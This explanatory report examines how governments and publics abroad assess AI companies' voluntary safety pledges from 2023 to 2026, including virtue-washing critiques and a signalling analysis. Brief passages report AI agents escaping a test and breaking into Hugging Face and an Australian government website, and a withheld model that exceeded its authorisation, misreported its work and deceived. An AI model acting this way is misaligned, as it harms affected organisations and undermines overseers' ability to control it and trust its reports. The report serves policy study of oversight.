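# How Governments and Publics Abroad Judge the Voluntary Safety Commitments of AI Companies

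## What AI companies have promised, and to whom

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems have publicly promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, guard them against theft, study their effects on society, and tell the public what the models can and cannot do. No law required this when the companies promised it. Governments asked for most of these safety promises, usually at a summit or a meeting with chief executives, and the companies made the best-known ones to the White House.

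Most of the companies are based in the United States, which has about 4% of the world's people. Governments and publics in other countries use these companies' systems, so they have to judge promises that they mostly did not negotiate.

### What a voluntary commitment is

A voluntary commitment, or pledge, is a company's public promise to follow a practice that no law requires at the time. The practice may later become law. The companies that joined the 2023 White House pledge agreed to follow it only until regulations on the same issues came into force.

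A pledge applies only to the companies that make it, while a law applies to every company within its reach and can be enforced with penalties. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out that a company faces no penalty if it declines to join, joins but does nothing, does only part of what it promised, or acts in a way that outsiders cannot check. They also see advantages in voluntary commitments, which let companies try different ways of meeting a promise and follow one approach across countries with different laws.

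A contract, like a voluntary commitment, is a promise that somebody chose to make, but it has another party who gave something in return and can sue if the promise is broken. Under an AI pledge, usually nobody is in that position, including the government that hosted the signing and the people who use the model. A code of practice, such as the European Union's code for general-purpose AI, follows a law that already imposes duties, and companies may sign the code to show that they meet them. An internal policy is an instruction from a company to its own staff, and the company can rewrite it without telling anyone. The line between an internal policy and a pledge is blurry, because people start to treat a policy as a promise once the company publishes it. The Seoul pledge of 2024 consisted largely of promises to write and publish such policies.

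Pledges are also partly subject to the law. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026) raises the possibility that a US agency such as the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business conduct, could punish a company for breaking a public promise. This enforcement would be indirect, and the US agency would decide whether to pursue it.

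### The White House commitments of 2023

The Biden administration secured the first major set of voluntary commitments in July 2023, from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple in July 2024. Of these sixteen companies, only Cohere (Canadian) and Stability AI (British) came from outside the United States.

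The companies made eight commitments:

1. to red-team their models, meaning to have insiders and outsiders attack them in tests, for risks that range from biological weapons to harm to society;
2. to share information about dangers with governments and with each other;
3. to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft;
4. to reward outsiders who find and report vulnerabilities;
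5. to develop ways of marking or tracing AI-made content;
6. to report publicly on what their models can do and how safe they are;
7. to prioritise research on societal risks;
8. to put AI to work on large problems such as climate change and the early detection of cancer.

The scope of the pledge changed between the first two rounds. In July it covered only models more powerful overall than every model the industry had released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In September the White House redefined it to cover models more powerful than the best the company itself had made. The July wording would have required very little of the September companies, since a firm some way behind OpenAI could release models for years without surpassing the industry's best. Neither version covered the models that people around the world were already using in 2023.

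Neither the White House nor the companies created a way to monitor the commitments. Wang and colleagues point out that only the sixth, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company might have kept the other seven without leaving any evidence that outsiders could find. The Biden administration's executive order on AI ended after the next change of government, but nobody formally revoked the commitments.

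### Seoul, May 2024

The British and South Korean governments announced the next set, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at a summit on AI safety on 21 May 2024. Sixteen companies had agreed to them. A frontier model is one whose general capability is at or near the highest available at the time. The American signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Seven of the sixteen came from elsewhere: Cohere, the French company Mistral AI, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, Zhipu.ai from China, and two organisations that Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists under the Middle East, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). A group of Chinese companies made their own commitments in December 2024.

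The central promise was much stronger than anything in the 2023 pledge. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reports that the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks. To keep this promise, each company would assess its models' risks throughout their life cycle, set thresholds above which it would consider a severe risk intolerable, and explain how it would stay below them. It would publish all of this in a safety framework before the next summit, in France.

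The company chooses the threshold, runs the tests that show whether a model has crossed it, and decides whether its precautions are sufficient. It could therefore keep its promise to stop at the threshold by setting it very high.

The signatories also agreed to follow existing good practices, most carried over from 2023: red-teaming, security for model weights, rewards for outsiders who report flaws, and research on societal risks.

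### Washington, September 2026

On 29 September 2026, two months after OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, President Trump met the heads of the leading American companies at the White House. They signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Those who signed personally were Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI, Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia, and Trump.

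The text, which The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes at length, consists mainly of four layers of control, each of which checks the one below:

1. The company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, above all in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and makes sure that they do not break into systems in unintended ways. (Alignment is the degree to which a model pursues what its makers intend.)
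2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any faults.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and sees to it that the company puts problems right.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards, and accepted that it might make sense to turn the four layers into law over time. Trump called the agreement "morally binding". Duball found no announced mechanism for enforcing it (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, 2026).

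In early December the White House's AI task force and the companies agreed on a timetable for the Joint Commitment. The internal teams and the partnerships with outside evaluators should exist by 31 December 2026, and the controls and board committees by 31 January 2027. LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (2026) that it is unclear what would happen to a company that missed these dates. Still, the dates make it possible to check on a set day whether a company has done what it promised, which the 2023 pledge never did.

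### Paris and Dumfries House, November and December 2026

Two further texts followed in Europe within ten weeks. On 9 November 2026 nine governments and nine companies signed the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security, which the Government of the Netherlands published (2026). The governments were those of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The developers among them committed to disclosing their models' capabilities and limitations, and to building in ways to shut a model down, even during training. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta among those that did not sign.

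The Dumfries House Principles are looser. King Charles III gathered AI leaders at Dumfries House, a Scottish estate, in September 2026. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that works on transatlantic relations, then ran confidential talks on a text and published it on 4 December, when the King held a reception at Buckingham Palace. Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) reproduces the headings of the ten principles. Under them, AI is an engine of human progress, and prudence at the frontier is common sense. AI must serve people and the environment, power over it must be accountable, and humans must stay accountable where the stakes are highest. The principles apply to both the physical and digital worlds. AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design, its benefits and burdens should be shared fairly, and it should widen opportunities for fulfilling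 work and for education.

None of the ten headings mentions a company or a developer, so it is hard to say that any particular company has broken a promise. The text under them is more specific. Freedom Bunker's *'Little Time To Lose'* (2026) highlights a rule that decisions to kill, to convict, or to deny somebody care or liberty must remain real human decisions, and a call for international agreement on red lines such as bioweapons and AI that copies itself. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) quotes a line under which developers and deployers should share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms".

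Accounts differ on whether the companies signed. LaCasse calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories. Freedom Bunker reports that none of the companies formally signed, and the Cypriot newspaper Politis, in *Machina Carta* (2026), says the principles bind no one because there is no signed document. The foundation's announcement, *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), supports the account that the companies did not sign. It names Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon as participants who contributed, contains no list of signatories, and disclaims any aim of prescribing a regulatory system. The companies' documented support is therefore limited to helping write the principles and attending the party.

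### The promise to research societal risks

Societal risks are harms that AI may do to groups of people or to a society's institutions, rather than to a single user. In 2023 the companies promised to "prioritize" research on these risks, and the heading of that commitment mentions harmful bias, discrimination and privacy. The text under the heading is broader and weaker. In it, the companies commit "generally" to empowering their trust and safety teams, advancing safety research, advancing privacy and protecting children.

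To score companies on this commitment, Wang and colleagues broke its wording down into four yes-or-no questions: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances AI safety research, takes steps on privacy, and takes steps to protect children. A company could get a yes on all four without having studied discrimination.

"Prioritize" is no firmer, since the text doesn't specify a budget, a number of researchers, or what the research should take priority over. It also doesn't specify which society's risks companies should study. Testing a model for racial bias in American English and testing it for caste bias in Hindi both count as research on harmful bias, but an Indian regulator would probably care which one a company had done.

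In Seoul, the promise to study what AI does to societies remained as one item in the list of good practices, now about societal risks from frontier models. It is missing from the four layers of the 2026 Joint Commitment, where the named dangers are cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems. The Paris signatories likewise emphasise dangerous misuse and loss of control. The Dumfries House text covers societal matters, such as manipulation of children and the local effects of data centres, but includes no promise to research them under any of its ten headings. Over three years, the promise of societal research has faded from the main pledges, while promises about catastrophic misuse and loss of control have become more detailed.

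### The promise to report capabilities and limits

The promise to publish information about models matters most to people far from a company's headquarters, because it is the one that gives them something to read. Companies usually try to meet it by releasing a model with a model card, a document that describes the model's capabilities, limits and safety tests.

The 2023 version is fairly detailed. Wang and colleagues drew seven indicators from it, more than from any other commitment: capabilities, limitations, appropriate uses, inappropriate uses, safety evaluations, societal risks, and the adversarial tests the company used to decide whether the model was fit for release. But it does not specify how much detail companies must give. A company could report limitations by publishing two hundred pages of test results, including failures, or one page warning that the model may make mistakes.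 The commitment also sets no deadline and does not require companies to report how a model performs in languages other than English.

In the Seoul commitments, companies promised to be publicly transparent about how they manage risk, except where publication would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". In those cases they should still give more detail to trusted actors, such as governments. An exception of this kind is reasonable, since a company should not publish instructions for misusing its model. But the company decides when the exception applies, and outsiders who don't know what it has withheld cannot tell whether it decided fairly.

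Under the Joint Commitment, reports go to a committee of the company's own board. The signatories said they hoped the four layers would give customers and the public confidence, but none of the layers provides for publication. In Paris, the developers committed to "disclose model capabilities, limitations, and known risks". This resembles the 2023 commitments, but it does not specify who would receive the disclosures. The next clause, on letting independent evaluators test models, uses the word "appropriate" twice. The Dumfries House Principles call for AI that is transparent by design but do not require reporting.

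Some of this vagueness may come from getting so many different companies to agree to one text. The 2023 commitments applied equally to OpenAI, which trains frontier models, and to firms that mostly do not develop models. Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had reached it. The Joint Commitment partly does this, since one can check whether a board committee exists, though that does not show whether the committee is any good.

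### Who received the promises

The two White House pledges were American in whom they were meant to serve, as well as in who was invited. When the Biden administration announced the 2023 commitments, it undertook to remind the companies of their responsibilities and to "keep Americans safe". The Joint Commitment mentions the world after the American people. A government that receives a promise also gains some practical advantages. It can summon the companies again, as Washington did, and agree dates with them. It may get information that the companies do not publish and, if the Cato Institute is right about the Federal Trade Commission, it may be able to punish a breach. A ministry in Nairobi or Jakarta has only the public wording and whatever else the companies choose to publish.

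Other countries have obtained promises of their own. At the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, several companies agreed to let a British government institute test their models before release. Summits in Seoul and Paris also produced signed texts. But these events tend to draw fewer or more junior participants than those in Washington. Google and Meta signed in Washington but not in Paris. Huang signed in Washington but did not attend the Buckingham Palace reception. Anthropic's chief executive went to the White House, while its regional policy leader, Liam Booth-Smith, went to the Palace. Google DeepMind did send its co-founder and chair, Demis Hassabis, to the Palace.

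An outsider can judge a pledge in at least six ways, and these can lead to different conclusions. For example, a company might do exactly what it promised, even though the promise was never much use to anyone abroad.

- Is it sincere, or does the company mainly want the reputation?
- Has the company kept it, and can anyone outside tell?
- Is it sufficient, or does the country need a law as well?
- Does the company owe it to us, or only to its own government and customers?
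- Is it strategically neutral, or does it serve one country's interests against another's?
- Does its idea of acceptable use fit our values?

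## The charge of virtue-washing

Critics tend to attack a company's sincerity before anyone has had time to check what it did. In 2023 Consumer Watchdog, an American campaign group, dismissed the White House commitments as a "virtue signaling public relations move". The more precise charge of virtue-washing is that a company gains a reputation for good conduct from promises that change little of what it does.

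Both halves of that definition are needed. A company has not virtue-washed if people ridicule its empty promise, or if it earns their praise with two years of expensive work.

### What counts as virtue-washing

The definition leaves out motive. Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade's 2025 paper *How Can We Know if You are Serious?* compared scholarly definitions of ethics-washing, an older and narrower term, and found that they all describe a company that signals a commitment to ethics and a mismatch between that signal and something else about the company. Some scholars look for the mismatch in what the company does, and others in what it wants, such as good publicity or a delay to regulation. The paper uses conduct because outsiders can observe it. The Carnegie Council, an American ethics institute, instead defines ethics-washing as "feigning" ethical consideration. Showing that a company is feigning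 requires knowing what its people really think, which a regulator in another country will rarely know about a company in San Francisco.

Suppose a company promises to test every new model for safety in Swahili before release. Twenty translated questions would satisfy the promise, and the company was already asking them, but a minister in Nairobi praises the promise anyway. This is virtue-washing, even though the company has done exactly what it promised. It is also safety-washing, which is virtue-washing done to gain a reputation for safety in particular. Ethics-washing is virtue-washing that relies on the language of ethics, with published principles, ethics boards and professors on advisory panels.

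Now suppose the company tells governments that everyone should test in local languages, while its lobbyists work against a bill that would require it. That is hypocrisy, and it needs no promise at all. ControlAI's *Artificial Guarantees*, a list compiled by a group that campaigns for stricter AI laws, makes this accusation against Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. It sets his view that governments should create testing and auditing regimes beside lobbying against the testing and auditing that California regulators proposed. (One can favour audits and still think a particular bill is badly written, so the pairing doesn't settle the matter.)

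The company might instead hire Swahili speakers, fall behind schedule and release the model untested. It would then have broken a meaningful promise. This could be worse for a Kenyan user than virtue-washing, but the remedy is to enforce the promise, whereas an empty promise would have to be rewritten first.

The idea of "virtue-washing" is about as old as AI companies' promises, but the word has rarely been applied to them. Critics mostly talk of virtue signalling or use one of the narrower terms. The closest scholarly term is probably "economies of virtue", which *Economies of Virtue* (Phan, 2022) uses to describe how "ethics" circulates in big technology companies.

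### From greenwashing to safetywashing

All these words come from "greenwashing", which means misleading people into thinking a product or company is good for the environment. Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, credits the term "ethics-washing" to the internet-law scholar Chris Marsden, who used it at a conference in Cambridge in May 2018.

Wagner complained that ethics had become the easy option for governments that could not or would not regulate. He described a conference panel at which a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team stressed how ethically the company behaved, but blamed the British government when it came to the health data of 1.6 million people, which DeepMind had received without a legal basis. He criticized the European Commission almost as harshly for planning to base AI ethics guidelines on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Charter was already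 law, so Wagner asked why the Commission didn't just call for companies to implement it. He argued that people can't go to court over a right once it has been turned into ethical guidance.

The Commission asked a group of 52 experts to write the guidelines. The group included 23 people from companies, three from industry lobbies, and four specialists in ethics. In *No red lines*, Klöver and Fanta reconstruct what happened from interviews with members. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who develops algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had to propose "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out altogether. Their list included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that hide that they are AI. Industry members pressed the group to drop the term, and neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable"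 appears in the final text.

Slides that Metzinger (2019) prepared for an event at the European Parliament that March describe the guidelines as "strongly industry-dominated". In an April 2019 newspaper article, excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called them the best text in the world on the subject, but also a compromise he was not proud of. He also described ethics debates as "elegant public decorations for a large-scale investment strategy". He used the term ethics-washing for companies' practice of keeping an ethical debate going to postpone or prevent legislation. Metzinger thought that governments did this too. Haggstrom (2019), a Swedish mathematician who had worked with him on drafts, quoted with approval the article's description of the companies' aim as "to buy time".

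The best-known case, from the same weeks, is Google's. On 26 March 2019 Google announced an outside council to help it apply its AI principles, and nine days later it dissolved the council after criticism of the membership. The members were unpaid outsiders who would have met four times a year to give advice that Google's research teams were free to ignore. Biddle and his co-authors focus more on this design, and they propose judging such bodies by their power. A body has power, they argue, only if abolishing it would seriously disrupt the rest of the organisation. By the same test, a promise has no power if a company could drop it without anyone on its staff having to do anything differently.

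By the end of 2019 the accusation was common enough to produce a reaction. Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, agreed that ethics-washing was on the rise, but argued that its critics had begun to treat moral philosophy itself as a cover story, which she called "ethics bashing". She saw ethics as a way of comparing policies, and thought the comparison may well favour a law. Her warning applies to pledges too, since a critic who calls all of them washing has no reason to read any new one. Green (2021), in *Technology Ethics in Action*, was more critical of technology ethics, finding it vague, toothless and subordinate to corporate incentives in practice. Green thought the real dispute was over who gets to define "ethical".

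As companies shifted their attention from ethics to safety, the vocabulary of the criticism changed too. *Beware safety-washing*, a post on a forum for people who worry about advanced AI, drew on the idea of greenwashing to warn readers not to believe too easily that a company takes the danger seriously. By 2024 researchers were also using "safetywashing" in a technical sense, to mean presenting a model's gains in general ability as gains in safety. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, describes the older idea as ethics becoming "a reputational asset rather than a binding constraint", a description that fits both periods.

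### The argument and its weak points

Set out in steps, the charge against a pledge runs as follows.

1. The company gains a reputation for responsibility from the pledge.
2. The pledge is vague or describes what the company already does. It therefore has no additionality, meaning that the company behaves just as it would have without it.
3. The pledge weakens or delays binding rules, an effect known as pre-emption.
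4. Therefore the pledge serves the company's image and not anyone's safety.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says that Anthropic used a "veneer of safety" to market itself. Governments that host a signing can also improve their reputations. In Tech Brew's *The problem with Big Tech's voluntary AI safety commitments* (2023), Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, said the Biden White House wanted to look as if it were doing something.

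A pledge can also bring ridicule. Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked* collects reactions to the Joint Commitment of September 2026. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, found it "deeply unimpressive" because it lets companies define safety for themselves and sets no consequences for a breach. President Trump told reporters that he was seeing "tremendous self-policing", according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to 'self-police' AI development*. The pledge may have done very little for the companies' standing with experts abroad but a good deal for their standing with Trump, who is the person best placed to regulate them.

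A deeper objection is that a company does nothing wrong by gaining a reputation from a promise. A company that makes a voluntary commitment gets mostly credit in return, and it keeps the commitment mostly for fear of losing that credit. In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training and not to deploy a model if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards. It dropped the promise in February 2026, and Futurism's *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge* accused it of contradicting its whole reason for existing. A company that had never made the promise would not have faced that accusation. Companies do usually gain reputation from their commitments, then, but this counts against them only if the rest of the argument holds.

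**Additionality.** The charge that the commitments added little to existing practice is strong on paper. Consumer Watchdog pointed out in 2023 that many companies already tested their own models. It also noted that the commitments did not specify who would do the testing or what it had to include, and that the promise to watermark AI-made content did not cover chatbots. Bender suspected that the commitments were vague because the companies would not agree to anything more specific. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a newsletter article, makes the same complaint about the Joint Commitment. It describes the text as 308 words long, with "should" throughout, and asserts that every frontier developer that signed already had all four layers of control.

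That last assertion may go too far. The December timetable for putting the layers in place would be odd if all of them had existed in September. But the companies may have agreed to dates they had already met, and an outsider can't easily tell whether they did.

Wagner's article lists minimum conditions for a serious commitment, which anyone in any country can check against a commitment's text. In his view, such a commitment must involve the people affected early and regularly, provide for independent outside oversight, and explain how decisions were reached. It must also rest on a stable and justified list of standards, not substitute for human rights, and make clear what happens when it conflicts with the law. The Joint Commitment does reasonably well on outside oversight, since it calls for an independent auditor or evaluator, but poorly on nearly everything else, because it leaves the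 standards to the companies and requires no publication.

The best evidence on the other side comes from an earlier wave of promises. De Laat (2021), in *Companies Committed to Responsible AI*, searched for what 24 companies with serious AI expertise had done to carry out their commitments. Each had published AI principles or joined the Partnership on AI, an industry and civil-society body. Fourteen had announced no concrete change in how they governed AI. Eight had an ethics committee or something similar, and only three of those (SAP, Salesforce and DeepMind) also had outside advisers. Half of the 24 had produced neither training materials nor software.

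Google, Microsoft and IBM had gone further than the other companies by building and giving away tools that measure whether a model treats groups of people differently, explain individual predictions, and protect private data or resist attacks. Google employees had also proposed the model card. De Laat concluded that it would be wrong to call all this mere ethics-washing.

His study refutes the claim that corporate promises are always empty, but it does not show that the promises caused the work. De Laat notes that giving tools away was not pure altruism, since outsiders improve the code, the code may become a standard, and users may become paying customers. Google might have built the tools without publishing any principles. He also relied on what the companies reported about themselves, and could not find out whether any product had changed or any project had stopped. In February 2021, while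 he was finishing the paper, Google fired Margaret Mitchell, who had led the work on model cards.

Even so, the gap between three companies and the other 21 is hard to reconcile with a blanket accusation. Compliance with the later White House pledge varied similarly, with Wang and colleagues' scores ranging from 13% to 83%.

Some companies have openly presented voluntary codes as a way to avoid a law. De Laat quotes a report in which the German software company SAP said a global code of conduct could "serve as a market-driven alternative to AI-specific regulation". Voluntary guidelines can also delay laws without anyone intending it. The EU's expert group was supposed to recommend laws as well as write guidelines, but in November 2018 it suspended its discussion of laws for fear of finishing the guidelines late. In India, The Tribune's opinion article *Is Amodei's call for an AI pause self-serving*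 raised the suspicion in September 2026 that Amodei's proposals for a slowdown and a standards body were meant to avoid a law. The article predicted that the companies themselves would run the standards body, but it offered no evidence of Amodei's intentions.

De Laat counters that the promises of 2018 did not delay regulation. Pressure from governments and civil society kept growing, and from the middle of that year Microsoft, IBM and Google began to accept publicly that regulation was coming. About ten of the 24 companies he studied ended up endorsing it, mostly for high-risk uses. His paper predates the EU's AI Act, but the Act's passage in 2024 supports his argument. The Act bans some of the practices Metzinger had wanted prohibited, including social scoring.

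The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) describes the pledge as "designed to advance" a legal regime for generative AI. No such federal law followed in the United States, and Trump said in September 2026 that the companies could monitor themselves without more regulation. This looks like pre-emption, though it counts as that only if the pledge made a difference, which is also the condition for counting as additional. Washington might well have passed no law in either year even without the pledges. Bender thought that a divided Congress had left the Biden White House unable to do much else, and Trump had called warnings about the danger of AI a hoax before anybody signed. Survey experiments can at least test one part of the pre-emption argument, whether hearing of a pledge makes people less supportive of regulation.

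AI Central instead suspects that the companies want to shape the law rather than block it. They had spent September asking for binding federal oversight, then signed something much weaker. If Congress later turns the pledge's four layers into law, the signatories will already comply, while smaller developers and those who publish their models' weights will have to pay to catch up. On this account, the pledge would make a law more likely, and the objection would be that the signatories had shaped it to suit themselves.

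If a pledge has no additionality, it cannot make anyone safer by changing what the company does. If it also involves some pre-emption, it does harm, even if everyone who signed it was sincere. The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that additionality is absent, which has to be shown for each pledge, or even each clause.

### What a signature tells an outsider

A promise may reveal something about the company that made it, whether or not it changes the company's conduct. Economists usually analyze what such an act reveals using the idea of a costly signal, which goes back to Michael Spence's work in the 1970s on why employers value degrees. A costly signal shows sincerity because an insincere actor would find it too burdensome to send.

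Call a company sincere if it would give up substantial profit to keep its models safe. Let *g* be what a company gains when people believe this of it, in customers, recruits or leniency from regulators. Let *c*ₛ be the cost of some act to a sincere company and *c*ᵢ the cost to an insincere one. The act separates the two kinds of company only if

*c*ₛ < *g* < *c*ᵢ

so that the sincere company finds the act worth its price and the insincere one does not. If the cost is below *g* for both, both will do it, and an observer learns next to nothing. Signing the Joint Commitment took a trip to Washington and lunch.

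The same act can cost an insincere company more than a sincere one, which has often already paid for the work involved. For example, a company with a large safety team can let in an auditor at little extra cost, while a company without one would have to build a team or be caught. This difference depends on someone actually sending the auditor. If nobody can check a promise, an insincere company can make it without spending anything.

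Critics complain that pledges only repeat existing practice. Such a pledge changes nothing at companies that already follow the practice. It could still show which companies follow it, provided that the pledge is specific and somebody verifies it, because other companies would find it hard to join. Vagueness is a worse fault than repetition, because a vague pledge neither changes what companies do nor shows which ones follow the practice.

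Suppose, purely for illustration, that half of 200 companies are sincere, so an observer who knows nothing else about a company gives it a 50% chance of sincerity. If 95% of the sincere companies and 80% of the insincere ones sign a pledge, the signatories are 95 sincere companies and 80 insincere ones. A signatory's chance of being sincere is then 95 out of 175, or 54%, so learning that a company has signed raises the observer's estimate by only four percentage points.

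Suppose there are 100 sincere companies and 100 insincere ones, and that 40 of the sincere companies but only 5 of the insincere ones would withhold a finished model on safety grounds. The chance that a company which withholds its model is sincere is then 40 out of 45, or 89%.

| What the observer sees | Sincere companies (of 100) | Insincere companies (of 100) | Chance that the company is sincere |
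|---|---|---|---|
| Signs the pledge | 95 | 80 | 54% |
| Refuses to sign | 5 | 20 | 20% |
| Withholds a finished model | 40 | 5 | 89% |

The strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely one group is to take an action than the other. Most sincere companies wouldn't withhold a model, but they are eight times as likely to do so as the others, so withholding one is strong evidence here. Refusing to sign is also more informative than signing, although real companies can have good reasons to refuse, such as a badly drafted text.

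A signal can also go out of date. Amodei has said that in the summer of 2022 he held back a powerful Anthropic model because he was worried about the risks. A few months later OpenAI released ChatGPT and got the publicity. Anthropic gave up a lot by waiting, so by the reasoning above, the decision was good evidence about the company in 2022. Anthropic then made its promise in 2023 and removed it in 2026. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, explained that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In our terms, he was claiming that *c*ₛ had risen above *g*, so that even a sincere company would now decline to make such a commitment. But an insincere company would give the same explanation. Futurism noted that Anthropic also had a $200 million Pentagon contract at stake that week, though the contract was under threat because the company had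 refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, a refusal that is itself fairly costly.

### The model OpenAI held back

On Monday 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes a statement by Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on keeping to what it was authorised to do and on how it told users about the work it had done. Jain described a trade-off, since a model that never oversteps may also give up too easily, and GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models.

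Press accounts were blunter. Boston 25 News' *OpenAI halts release of new artificial intelligence model amid safety concerns* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the model had shown high levels of what OpenAI regarded as deception. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026), summarising the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI had aimed to launch the model in October and that it was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. It adds that major AI companies rarely call off a release for safety reasons.

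The 89% figure in the example applies to this kind of act. OpenAI had paid to build the model and gave up whatever it would have earned. But the figure depends on the assumption that only 5% of insincere companies would do the same, which is probably too low in this case.

OpenAI had other models to sell. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports that the company had unveiled GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more GPT-6 models the week before, and that a spokesperson promised others soon. The faults also mattered commercially, because a business that pays for an AI agent does not want it to exceed its instructions and then misreport what it did. A company that cared only about revenue might therefore have held the model back for repairs. The timing also gave OpenAI reasons to look careful. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July,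 the Federal Trade Commission had been investigating it for weeks, according to AI Central, and the meeting with Trump was the next day.

Suppose 20% of insincere companies would have withheld a model in those circumstances. The observer's estimate that the company is sincere then falls from 89% to 67%, which is still far higher than a signature alone would justify. What OpenAI did seems to be real evidence of sincerity, though the circumstances weaken it.

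Newspapers outside the United States reported the decision alongside bad news about OpenAI. Israel National News mentioned the Hugging Face break-in and the other incidents that OpenAI had disclosed since. In the United Arab Emirates, Khaleej Times ran an Agence France-Presse story, *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026), which mentions a study that the British government's AI Security Institute published the same day. The study found that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already launched, carried out unprompted cyberattacks in simulations significantly more often than two of its predecessors. Neither newspaper quotes a foreign official who thought more highly of OpenAI because of its restraint.

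Holding back a release also does little to reduce the danger that other governments had just faced. Boston 25 News notes that many of the known incidents involved internal models that OpenAI never planned to release. In one, OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government website for health statistics. OpenAI apologised to Australia on the same Monday, admitting that it should have shared its early findings sooner and kept the agencies informed.

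An observer in Canberra therefore received two pieces of evidence about OpenAI on the same day. If an insincere company is twice as likely as a sincere one to keep an affected government waiting (another illustrative figure), the late disclosure lowers the estimated probability that OpenAI is sincere from 67% to 50%, where it stood before OpenAI withheld anything.

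## Whether the promises were kept, as judged from abroad

Outsiders can only estimate whether a company means its promises, but they should be able to look up whether it has kept them. They often can't, mostly because of how the promises are worded.

### What it takes to break a pledge

Suppose a company promises to publish a safety report in Portuguese within seven days of releasing any model in Brazil, and accepts that Brazil's data protection authority will decide whether the report is good enough. After seven days, anyone can check whether the report exists, and the authority can rule on its quality. It is easy to tell whether the company broke this promise because the promise has a definite text, a deadline, an act that outsiders can observe, and a judge the company accepted beforehand.

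The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework before the French summit comes close to this standard. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations agency for telecommunications, gives the deadline as 10 February 2025 and mentions a public tracker that civil-society groups released after that date.

Breaches of most of the other commitments are much harder to prove. The text that the UK government published uses the phrase "as appropriate" four times in eight paragraphs. For example, companies should consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate", so a company that considered none could claim that doing so wasn't appropriate. Companies also promised to report their models' capabilities and limitations publicly, but they set no deadline. Other promises concern conduct that outsiders can't see, such as investing in safeguards against employees who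 might steal a model.

The text also doesn't appoint anyone to judge whether companies have kept their commitments. The closest equivalent is a company's "home government", the government of the country where it is headquartered. For Google or OpenAI that is the American government, which gets no power to rule that a company has broken its commitments. Signatories may even change their approach to any of the eight paragraphs, as long as they tell the public and explain why.

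### Thirty questions for sixteen companies

Anyone scoring companies on a pledge like this must first decide what they promised. For the 2023 White House commitments, Wang and colleagues settled on 30 yes-or-no questions, with wording taken from the pledge. They answered every question for all 16 signatories, producing 480 scores.

A company got a point if documents it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the question described. The researchers ignored press reports, leaks and outside analyses. Two of them scored every question separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76%. The whole team settled the rest by discussion. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to the pledge's ambiguous wording.

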